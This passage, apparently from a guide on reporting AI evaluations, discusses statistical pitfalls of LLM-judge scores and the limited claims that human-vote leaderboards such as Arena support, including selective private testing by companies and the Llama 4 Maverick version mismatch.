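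For LLM judges, the evidence is a set of examples rather than a rate. Arawjo cites eleven papers, most of them from 2025 and 2026, whose authors ran significance tests directly on judges' scores, which risks false findings. Arawjo doesn't blame them, because few researchers in these fields knew how to correct the scores. A full-text search of the ACM's large digital library of computing papers found only ten results for "prediction-powered inference", one such correction.

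### Leaderboards based on human votes

A leaderboard based on human votes counts as human evaluation under the rule, but a high rank supports only a narrow claim. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a model's rank reflects how often the site's visitors preferred its answers. It doesn't show that a bank's customers would prefer the model, that it makes fewer factual errors, or that it would do well in a 30-turn conversation.

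A difference between neighbouring ranks may also mean very little, since removing a tiny share of the votes can change which model comes first. Authors should therefore cite the scores and their intervals along with the rank. They should also check that the score isn't a provisional AutoEval score, because a claim based on one isn't supported by human evaluation.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises how some companies tested several private versions of a model on the site and published only the score they liked best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Companies can use this data to adapt their models to the tastes of the site's visitors. Several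 of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but that doesn't invalidate their main criticism.

Choosing the best of several private versions inflates a score just as choosing the best of several prompts does. With 3,000 votes for each of 27 equally good versions, the top score would typically be about 13 points too high. A 13-point lead means winning just under 52% of votes, so luck alone could reorder close rivals but couldn't turn a weak model into a leading one.

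The organisers rejected the charge of unfairness because every company could decide how many versions to submit, and they disputed some of the paper's figures. But equal access to private testing doesn't make the reported scores unbiased. Testing many versions can help a company find one that people really prefer, and new votes after release should remove most of the luck from its score. Readers still can't tell from new votes by the same visitors whether a model has become better for anyone else. Publishing the number of private versions would at least let readers judge how much selection had taken place.

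The version people voted on may also differ from the one users get. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version adapted for conversation. The publicly released version later ranked about 30 places lower. Authors who cite a rank should give the date and the exact version, and check that this version is the system their paper describes.
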